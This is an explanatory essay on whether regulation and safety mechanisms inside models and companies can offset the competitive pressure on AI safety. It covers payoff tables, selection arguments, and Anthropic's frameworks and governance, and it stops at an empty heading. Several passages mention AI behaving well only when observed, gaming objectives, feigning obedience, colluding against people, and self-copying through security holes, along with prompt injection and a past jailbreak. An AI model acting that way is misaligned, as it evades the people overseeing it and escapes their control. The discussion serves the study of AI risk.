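# Can regulation and internal safety mechanisms offset the competitive pressure that erodes AI safety?

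## The question, the three safeguards and the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. For the most capable systems, much of that work falls to the companies that build them. These companies compete with one another, and one that moves fast can win customers and investors that a more careful one loses. Researchers have proposed three safeguards against this pressure: well-designed model training, safety mechanisms inside the models and the companies, and regulation from outside. Some people expect competition to weaken every safeguard until someone limits the competition itself, while others think that good companies or good laws can keep standards up while companies compete.

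### Who competes, and for what

A *developer* is a company that builds advanced AI models, and a *frontier developer* builds the most capable ones. In late 2026 the frontier developers are a few American companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was ahead in June, with OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) behind it. It also reported that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. By December Anthropic had held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one.

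Chinese developers follow closely, many of them with *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, became public on November 4, its score was level with that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The true gap may be wider, since companies can reach a score with private models long before they release one. Even so, if Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 back for nine more weeks of testing, an open-weight model with about the same score would have appeared at nearly the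 same time.

AI developers compete most visibly for revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still considered this a slow quarter and attributed it partly to a weak period for Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Developers also compete on price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had built Anthropic's business. If such models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, frontier developers' profit margins will shrink. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, raised the same worry about the United States, which has bet on frontier models and could lose ground to a cheaper alternative.

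Developers also compete for investment. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing power, which leaves little room for a slow year. Analysts thought that going public first could be decisive because there might not be enough demand for two such offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Developers compete for talent as well. Fortune, which ran Pejic's piece, reported that same week that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned down their offers.

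Being first may also bring an advantage specific to this industry, because developers increasingly use AI models to build better ones, so a lead could help a developer extend it. Mowshowitz identifies this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. *Competitive pressure* here means both what a developer gains by moving faster or spending less on safety than its rivals and what it loses if it does not.

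### What safety work is and what it costs

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risk management into identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the whole process. In practice, a developer works out how someone might misuse a model and tests whether it has dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. The developer also commissions a *red team*, a group that attacks the model to find its weaknesses. The developer may vet users, open access in stages and monitor the model once people are using it.

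All of this takes time, staff and computing power. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and tests and monitoring use machines that could otherwise train or serve the next model.

Sometimes safety also reduces performance. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an example from chess programs. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, two decades later, learned by playing against itself. It could have beaten Deep Blue easily and also mastered Go, but nobody could tell why it made a given move. A developer that had insisted on inspectable programs would have fallen behind. Hendrycks expects something similar of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than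 one told not to get caught.

The *safety cost*, which researchers often call the alignment tax, is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a model safer. It is not always positive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that tuning a model to users' preferences makes it less likely to produce toxic language and also more capable. Competition encourages developers to do this kind of safety work, but it also tempts them to advertise ordinary product improvements as safety, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "safetywashing". The problem is safety work that has a positive safety cost and doesn't help sell the product. The market gives developers only a weak incentive to do it, because many of the harms fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, like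 pollution, because the developer bears the full safety cost but gets only part of the benefit.

### Why each developer cuts corners

In a *collective action problem*, each party does best by doing something that leaves them all worse off when everyone does it. In overfishing, the textbook example, each boat gains by catching more, and one boat that catches less will not save the fish.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between careful work and cutting corners. The numbers below are invented and show only how much each developer likes each outcome, where 4 is the best.

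| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore cut corners and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This can happen even if neither is reckless or badly informed. Hendrycks and colleagues have this structure in mind when they define the AI race as pressure to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest".

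Suppose an authority imposes a 2-point fine on every developer that cuts corners. Cutting corners then earns 2 points against a careful rival and 0 against a careless one, while careful work still earns 3 and 1. Careful work now earns more whatever the rival does, and the same is true for any fine above 1 point. This is the argument for a *common rule*, a limit or duty that binds every competing developer at once. If the fine applies only to A, however, A becomes careful while B keeps cutting corners, so A gets 1 point and B gets 4. Customers could have the same effect as the fine if enough of them left careless developers.

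The table rests on two important assumptions. The first is that the developers choose only once, whereas real companies interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices. The second is that each developer would rather be in a race between two careless developers than be the only careful one. A developer convinced that such a race would end in catastrophe for everyone, including itself, would rank the race last, and would then do better to stay careful even against a careless rival.

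Some evidence from the industry fits the table. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Yet on Mowshowitz's reading, the company will slow the frontier only together with the whole industry. A developer in the situation the table describes would take that position, but so would one that preferred to go fast and wanted a respectable reason. The position therefore doesn't show which kind of developer Anthropic is.

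### Three safeguards and two meanings of "internal"

The grouping of safeguards into objectives, internal safety and institutions comes from Hendrycks's 2023 paper. A *training objective* is what an AI model gets rewarded for during training. It should reward the behaviour people want, but a badly chosen objective leaves a loophole. For example, an AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle the same three targets because that scored more than finishing the course.

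Even a good objective rewards only behaviour that someone can observe. Volkswagen sold cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. A model could also behave well only while being tested. Hendrycks therefore also proposes internal mechanisms: a requirement that the model report its beliefs honestly, a built-in "conscience" that blocks unacceptable actions, and tools for inspecting the model's inner workings.

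None of this governs interactions among many models and companies. Hendrycks gives that job to institutions. He includes coalitions of AI systems that restrain one another, but the institutions in most of the debate are regulators, laws and treaties. A regulator can set common rules and require a *third-party audit*, in which an outside body checks a company's claims.

Hendrycks uses "internal safety" to mean safety inside the AI. In discussions of companies, the phrase usually means a safety team or a board committee, and arguments about whether internal safety works often switch between the two meanings. A *model-level safeguard* is built into an AI model or attached to it, such as a built-in constraint, an honesty requirement or an inspection tool. A *company-level safeguard* is part of how the developer operates. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several, including a chief risk officer,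 an internal audit team that reports to the board, and staged release. The most common written form is the *safety framework*, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Some company-level safeguards govern who runs the firm. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and which generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders.

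The two levels can fail separately. A model may evade a sound inspection tool, or a company may have the tool but release the model before the inspection is finished. The company level matters more, though, because the company decides which safeguards to include in its next model and which to remove.

### Layers that fail together

No one in this debate claims that any single safeguard is enough. The usual answer is to combine several, which safety engineers call defence in depth. They often explain this with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack lets nothing through if the holes are in different places. Hendrycks compares the approach to using distancing, masks and vaccines in a pandemic, which are each imperfect but much stronger in combination.

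If each of three layers misses one dangerous fault in ten, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault one time in a thousand. They protect far less if the same pressure can disable all of them. Suppose that in one release out of twenty, a rush to market cuts the tests short, makes the risk officer give way and leaves the monitoring unready, so that none of the layers works. The chance that a fault gets through is then about 5%, some fifty times higher, however well the layers work in the other releases.

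Hendrycks and colleagues tell an invented story along these lines. A chief risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives answer that competitors do much less about safety and that better protections will be ready by the release date, so the officer signs off. On paper the company has an evaluation, a responsible executive and a research programme on safeguards, but all three fail to stop the approval once the executives point to competitors.

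The safeguards could also fail from a common cause other than competition. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine that work. In that case, the models being inspected help to build the inspections. Bengio and colleagues add that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately built systems seem to process information in similar ways.

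Competition may also weaken outside regulation. A regulator has no product to ship, so its weaknesses seem the most likely to differ from those of the other safeguards. But governments compete with each other too, and many see AI as economically and strategically important. They may hesitate to slow their own developers if other countries do not slow theirs.

### Four views

Some people think every safeguard will eventually fail unless someone limits the competition itself. Hendrycks comes close to this view. He expects less scrupulous systems to benefit from *selection pressure*, the tendency of AI designs that spread faster to become more common, whatever their other qualities. A second group thinks developers can keep their standards while competing, because safety helps sell products and *self-regulation*, in which an industry sets and polices its own standards, can deal with the rest.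 A third group agrees with the first that developers cannot manage this alone, but thinks rules binding all of them can offset the pressure, as the fine does in the table. A fourth group thinks regulation will fail or do harm, by missing foreign and open-weight rivals, by lagging behind the technology, or through *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

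The views overlap in places, and someone who distrusts regulators may distrust the companies just as much. They part on these points:

- how large the safety cost is, and whether real developers face choices like those in the table;
- whether training objectives and model-level safeguards survive once they cost a developer sales;
- whether developers keep their published commitments when keeping them becomes expensive;
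- whether common rules have made competing firms safer in other industries, and whether AI resembles those industries closely enough for the record to count;
- whether inspectors, auditors and regulators can stay independent of the companies they check;
- whether the AI rules now coming into force reach enough of the competitors, including those abroad and those whose models anyone can download.

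## The view that safeguards fail unless competition itself is limited

In the most developed case for this view, Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armies acts on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals, and could favour harmful systems even if no developer intends to build one. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht later reached a similar conclusion about companies, arguing that investors decide which ones keep competing.

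### Natural selection without biology

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all of them.

*Variation* means that individuals differ. Rival developers already build many AI systems, and customers adapt them further for different uses, such as in an army or a household. *Retention* means that each generation resembles the one before. Developers base new models on old ones and imitate their rivals' successes. Even when they train a model from scratch, they usually reuse the methods and data that worked last time. *Differential fitness* means that some variants spread faster than others, where "fitness" is how widely a system spreads. Systems that only seem useful spread as well as those that are. A system that a company can easily switch off is also less likely to last than one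 so embedded in daily operations that nobody wants to remove it.

Hendrycks expects these conditions to produce "selfish" AI systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whatever their intentions. Software that puts someone out of work by taking over a task can count. This definition is so broad that selection could favour selfish systems without favouring dangerous ones. He fears that the same process would also reward deception and the pursuit of power. He doubts that cooperation would evolve to protect people, because animals mostly cooperate with relatives or with partners who can return the favour. Very capable AI systems would not be our relatives and might need nothing from us.

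He also expects the process to be fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and an AI generation could take minutes while a human one takes decades.

### A worked example

Suppose two AI agent designs each have half the market, and the less safe one spreads 1.2 times as fast per generation, perhaps because it asks for permission less often. After one generation, the less safe design leads by 1.2 to 1. After ten, it leads by 1.2¹⁰ to 1, or about 6.2 to 1, which gives it about 86% of the market.

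Suppose fines or lost customers slow the less safe design until it spreads only 0.95 times as fast as its rival. After ten generations, its share falls to about 37%. The table also includes a weaker penalty, which leaves the design spreading 1.05 times as fast as its rival.

| Relative rate of the less safe design | Share after 10 generations | Share after 30 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 (no penalty) | 86% | over 99% |
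| 1.05 (weak penalty) | 62% | 81% |
| 0.95 (strong penalty) | 37% | 18% |

The weak penalty removes three quarters of the less safe design's advantage, but that design still takes over later. The long-run outcome depends on whether the rate ends up above or below 1.

On this account, safeguards work only by changing which AI designs spread. An inspection that finds a dangerous fault achieves nothing if the developer sells the model anyway. A careful developer can protect its own customers, but if its agent sells badly, those customers will be a shrinking share of the market. A safeguard can help by slowing the spread of unsafe designs or by making safe ones more attractive. If a safeguard costs little, developers can also add it to the design that is already winning the market.

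### What competition has already cost

Hendrycks thinks this process began long ago. Older programs such as Deep Blue had rules that people could inspect, along with other properties that help engineers make a system safe. They were modular, with separate parts for separate functions, so an engineer could test or replace one part alone. They also rested on mathematical theory that guaranteed certain results.

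Developers gave up these properties step by step. They first wrote rules by hand, then specified only the features a program should look for, then let programs learn the features from labelled examples, and finally let them learn from unlabelled data. Each step improved performance, but it also left people with less control and led to unexpected behavior. For example, within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, although OpenAI had tried to prevent this.

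This history supports part of the argument by showing that developers will accept an opaque system if it performs much better. Rivalry between companies may not have been the cause, because a single developer with no competitors would also have wanted programs that could hold a conversation, which the older methods could not produce. The history also doesn't show what developers do when the safer design is only slightly worse, which is the more common situation today.

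### Three countermeasures and their limits

Hendrycks finds a weakness in each of the three safeguards he proposes.

AI systems can game the objectives they are given. A designer who spots a loophole like the one in the boat-racing game can close it, but hidden behaviour is harder to deal with. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. Similarly, if developers shut down every AI system that misbehaves under observation, the few that misbehave only in private will survive and become more common.

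An AI can also do harm by achieving its objective too well. For example, people who rely on a very helpful AI may lose the ability to manage without it. As a partial remedy, Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which the AI simulates delegates who represent several moral theories and bargain and vote on what it should do. If utilitarianism were given a 40% chance of being right, it would get 40% of the delegates. This would make the AI less likely to pursue one value to an extreme, but the AI could still pretend to obey the vote.

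Since objectives cannot catch all deception, Hendrycks also considers inspecting an AI's internals. Suppose a tool could read an AI's beliefs perfectly and ensure that it reported them honestly. The AI could still mislead people if it sincerely believed that a harmful plan was safe. Humans often deceive themselves in this way. In one survey he cites, 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. An honesty check would not catch systems that are sincere but mistaken, and selection could make such systems more common.

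The artificial conscience would be a separate module that works even when nobody is watching, and researchers could train other networks to inspect an AI's network. Hendrycks supports both but warns that the AI's network may prove too complex to understand and that evolutionary pressure may produce AIs that get around any internal constraint. He calls internal mechanisms "necessary but not sufficient". In the worked example, a conscience that blocks profitable actions slows the spread of the agent that has it.

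He also wants institutions because even well-behaved agents can produce bad results together. The parts of large systems often work against each other. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture was urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that splits a goal among other AIs could face the same problem, because each of them may have its own goals.

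He proposes, among other institutions, an alliance of AI systems that would join forces against any member that tried to seize power. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It could work only while no single AI was stronger than all the others combined, which may not last because wealth and power tend to concentrate. The members might also conspire against people.

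The other institution is government. Hendrycks recommends regulating AI much as governments regulate aviation, and he points to arms-control treaties as proof that rival countries can agree to limit a danger. He also notes that laws mean little if nobody enforces them or if the enforcers break them. But he discusses regulation only briefly and is mostly hopeful about it, so he gives less reason to doubt it than to doubt the other safeguards, even though the question largely depends on it.

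### Why he wants less competition

Hendrycks expects even a combination of these measures to come under heavy pressure, and he ends by urging companies and countries to "extinguish competitive pressures" by cooperating.

His example of two countries at war shows why. Suppose military leaders estimate that giving their AI weapons more freedom carries a 10% chance of losing control of them. They also believe they will certainly lose the war if they hold back and the enemy does not. They may well accept the 10% risk, and so may the enemy. Both sides would be safer if neither took the risk, but no higher authority can penalize them for taking it.

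Where such an authority exists, the conclusion doesn't follow so easily. In the worked example, both designs still compete under the strong penalty, and competition then helps the safer one. To show that competition itself must end, Hendrycks also has to show that such penalties won't last, because companies will evade them and the governments that impose them are competing with each other. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the three conditions for natural selection.

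### The company version: investors decide

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (Hermle and Leicht, 2024) makes a similar argument without drawing on biology. It argues that training a frontier model costs so much that developers depend on investors and on the companies that supply computing power. These backers have to justify their spending, so they will not tolerate safety policies that reduce returns. Even a well-intentioned developer must act like a profit-maximiser or lose the resources that keep it at the frontier. The paper predicts that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", and advises people worried about AI to expect less from companies' internal rules and to scrutinise their lobbying more closely.

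Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, treats this prediction as having come true, because in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. The timing fits, although investors' impatience is only one of several reasons a company can drop a promise.

A commentator in the Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* expects investors to exert this pressure by sacking any chief executive whose balance between safety and competition displeases them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' votes would make this difficult. But investors could instead decline to pay for the next round of computing power, and a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments would soon struggle to meet them. If its rivals kept their funding, only the companies that investors preferred would eventually remain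 at the frontier.

Competitive pressures constrain a company less when it has a comfortable lead or large profits, because it can afford some safety work that doesn't pay. Hermle and Leicht's argument therefore applies best to developers that are short of money or in a close race, and is less useful for judging how much safety a rich market leader could buy.

### Which way does selection push?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, resemble their parents, and differ in how many offspring they leave. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Hendrycks draws his examples of selfishness from wild animals such as lions and cuckoos, whose breeding nobody controls. Boudry and Friederich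 argue that AI systems are still closer to dogs than to wild animals, because people decide which systems to copy, sell or delete.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection and replies that people in a competitive market are hardly free to choose. A company that keeps whichever model sells best is doing what natural selection would do, and one that refuses will lose to competitors that don't.

This answer depends on what sells. Boudry and Friederich point out that buyers can prefer safe products, courts can make companies pay for harm, and regulators can keep unsafe products off the market. Each of these lowers the relative rate of the less safe design. They add that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies will want AI systems that kill. The lines of descent are also less separate than in the worked example, because companies copy ideas from one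 another, which could spread cheap safety features as well as dangerous shortcuts.

The disagreement is thus about the strength and direction of selection, and Hendrycks measures neither. He says selection will be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, vary a lot and face strong competition. These conditions affect how strong selection is, but we can't infer its direction from them. If customers cared most about safety, stronger competition would make products safer sooner.

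*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested how much direction matters. The researchers set up populations of twenty AI agents that ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents earned money for answering a long arithmetic problem. The researchers removed any agent that went bankrupt and replaced it with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents were not told about this selection and received no feedback, so they could not adjust their behaviour to suit the market.

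Agents in one market paid fines for wrong answers, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Agents in another paid nothing for mistakes but were charged for every token (word fragment) they produced. Their answers became about half as long, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Wrong answers were not rewarded, but agents that wrote out less of their working cost less to run and also made more mistakes. In a third group, the researchers removed and copied agents at random and accuracy drifted upwards, so rewriting the instructions does not by itself explain the fall in the second market.

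The experiment supports both sides. When the market charged for errors, competition made the agents much better, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. When it didn't, a valuable quality disappeared even though nobody wanted that, as Hendrycks fears. But the researchers chose the prices and used a task in which working longer was already known to help, so we can't tell from the results which of the two markets the real one resembles.

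The strength of selection also matters because it affects how much time people have to respond. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) proves that selection can take many generations when the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage. In its example, a less safe design that starts with 1% of the market and spreads 1.2 times as fast needs about 25 generations to reach half. If it spreads only 1.02 times as fast, it needs about 232. Those 232 generations would take 58 years if each lasted three months, but less than ten days if each lasted an hour.

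The speed therefore depends heavily on who does the copying. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), people at first decide which systems receive computing power and so which lines grow. That could change. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite research in which language models exploited security holes to copy themselves to other computers without authorisation, though they acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. Boudry thinks they exaggerate the danger, but in *What Does AI Want?* he supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators would first need a measurable test of when a system can evolve well enough to need such controls.

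### Harms that buyers cannot see

Buyers can reject a faulty product only if they notice the fault. Suppose an AI agent causes a serious accident once in every 10,000 uses. A customer who tries it 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing no accident, and one who tries it 1,000 times still has about a 90% chance. Either customer can see on the first day that the agent is fast. Customers will therefore choose agents for their speed and rarely reject them for being dangerous. Buyers may also miss harms that develop slowly, and by the time these appear, the developer may have built several new models on the faulty one. Courts can penalise the company afterwards, but only up to the value of what it owns.

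Müller and colleagues also argue that as AI systems become more complex, the people choosing among them will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. They add that making a system easier to control can make it less useful, so even a developer that suspected a problem would have a reason not to fix it.

Boudry answers that breeders have always worked this way, changing dogs over thousands of years by choosing the ones they liked, without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but breeders could learn from their mistakes. He and Friederich mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous. A farmer who grew one could stop planting it, and the damage was limited. A catastrophic AI failure might allow no second attempt, and a deceptive system could hide the behaviour that people were trying to judge.

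How well buyers can protect themselves depends on the harm. They will notice wrong answers and may leave a developer that leaks their data. But their choices put little pressure on developers to prevent rare disasters, so that pressure would have to come from someone who looks for faults that could cause them before release and can penalize any developer.

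## The view that developers can keep safety standards while competing

Some people think developers can do much to offset competitive pressure themselves. They believe a careful company doesn't have to lose to careless ones, because safety attracts customers and staff, and rivals will copy safety practices to compete for them. The best-known advocate of this view is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so much of the case comes from someone with a stake in it.

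### What safety can earn

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, set out the economic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers who want safe products, and can tell which ones are safe, will pay more for them. An accident damages a company's reputation and may bring lawsuits or stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a selfish reason to be careful. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that unsafe drugs cost their makers too much. Regulators impose part of that cost, though, so the drug industry doesn't show that companies can maintain safety without regulation.

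Some AI risks already give customers a reason to choose carefully. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, to get past its safeguards. A business whose AI agent leaks its files this way bears the loss itself. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the success rates that developers reported for such attacks fell slightly across models released between April 2024 and July 2025, although attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Customers can notice and punish this kind of fault, though the figures don't show that they caused the improvement.

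Companies also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues assume purely profit-seeking companies to study the worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make them so. Founders and employees often care about the harm their products do, and this rarely pushes them towards less safety. Being first is also not always an advantage, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research. But a lead becomes more valuable if AI models speed up the work of building their successors.

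### When being careful is rational

Askell and colleagues also work out when a developer should be careful although it can't be sure that its rivals will be. Let *p* be the probability that developer A assigns to B's being careful. A's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if only A is, *c* if only B is, and *d* if neither is. A does better by being careful when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

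In the earlier table of two developers, *a* is 3, *b* is 1, *c* is 4 and *d* is 2. A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* if it is careful and 2 + 2*p* if it cuts corners, so it should cut corners even if it trusts B completely. If customers leave a developer that cuts corners while its rival is careful, and *c* falls from 4 to 2.5 as a result, the payoff from cutting corners becomes 2 + 0.5*p*. A should then be careful if *p* is above two thirds. If some of those customers also move to the careful developer and raise *b* from 1 to 1.5, A should be careful if *p* is above one half.

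Developers are therefore more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or lose more when everyone cuts corners. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A developer that lets others see its safety work gives them reason to expect it to be careful, which makes it less risky for them to be careful too. Distrust can spread in the same way. In 2018, OpenAI tried to reduce the stakes by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building general human-level AI before it did.

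Repeated dealings also help, because a developer that cheats can expect retaliation later. But Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the race more like a single round, and that a close race makes cooperation harder.

### The race to the top

Amodei wants to change these payoffs by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and market-like forces push its rivals to follow. His main example is recruitment. Once a few new hires have told rival companies which practice drew them to Anthropic, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Good researchers are scarce, so a rival that keeps losing them has a reason to match the practice even if its managers care little about safety. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers.

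Safety frameworks spread among AI developers at least partly through imitation. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and later wrote that it had hoped to set an example for others. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. That year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Governments were also drawing up AI frameworks at the time, which may explain some of the spread.

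The mechanism is also limited by what recruits and customers can see, a problem Amodei doesn't discuss. They can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its staff tested the last model thoroughly, so rivals have more reason to copy the framework than to do the work it describes.

### Why a careful company stays in the race

Amodei argues that a developer that fears catastrophe still has reason to build AI, because other companies would continue without it and the size of the risk depends on how they build it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, similarly argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

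The argument depends on how a careful developer affects its rivals, as an invented example shows. Suppose one company will be first to build a very dangerous model, and the careful developer has a 40% chance of being that company. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if it is first and 10% if a rival is. The total risk is then 6.8%, compared with 10% if the careful developer did not exist. But its presence also makes the race closer. If that raises the risk from a rival being first above about 15%, the world would be safer without the careful developer. If rivals copy its safety methods instead, its presence reduces the total risk even further.

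Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy and that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. It is hard to check whether the strategy has worked, because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

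### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a *capability threshold*, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons.

The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. It has to try hard to draw out the ability, or a dangerous model may look harmless. The developer also needs a safety margin, since models keep improving between tests. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the company later admitted that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

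If the model reaches the threshold, or tests can't rule out that it has, the framework requires a safeguard. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers, and it tightens security against theft of the model. It also pays outsiders who find ways around these protections.

The last step is to delay if the safeguard isn't ready. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Without this step, the company could put off everything a failed test required until after the launch.

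The 2026 version no longer contains that promise, though Anthropic can still choose to pause. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

### Why promise in advance

Managers find it easier to agree on a sensible safety limit months before a launch, when they don't yet know which product it will hold up or how close their rivals will be. At launch, they know roughly what a delay will cost, while the danger is uncertain and a test result may be open to argument. Once the company publishes the limit, staff and journalists can compare its conduct with its promise. In the earlier table, a promise that would lose a developer more than 1 point if broken has the same effect on its choice as the fine.

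A company's own safety promise also has the same weakness as a fine on one company, because it doesn't bind rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive gave much the same reason for dropping the pause commitment. A board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens to change his mind. But a promise loses much of its benefit if the company can drop it under pressure.

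A conditional promise could solve part of this problem. Suppose A binds itself to be careful if B is careful and to cut corners if B cuts corners. B now gets 3 points by being careful and only 2 by cutting corners, so both are careful. Anthropic's current policy contains promises like this, which apply where it can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same measures. Such promises work only if the companies can check on each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier developer with the kind of access employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes do. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever the others did.

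### Who can hold back a release

Someone inside the company must also be able to enforce the framework against colleagues who want to launch. An internal review team can check the tests, but it has little independence if it answers to the executive in charge of the product. A board committee can let the reviewers bypass that executive, provided it hears from them directly and can stop a release. Anthropic has channels through which employees can report suspected breaches of its framework, and a policy against retaliation.

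Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much that the directors' duty to stockholders obliged them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

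This status lets directors put safety first but gives them little reason to, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for creating another kind of stockholder, a five-seat trust that chooses most of the directors through a special share called Class T. The trust has no say in daily management. Anthropic expected it to matter mainly in extreme cases, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders have reason to test for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market above everything else.

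### What changed when Anthropic went public

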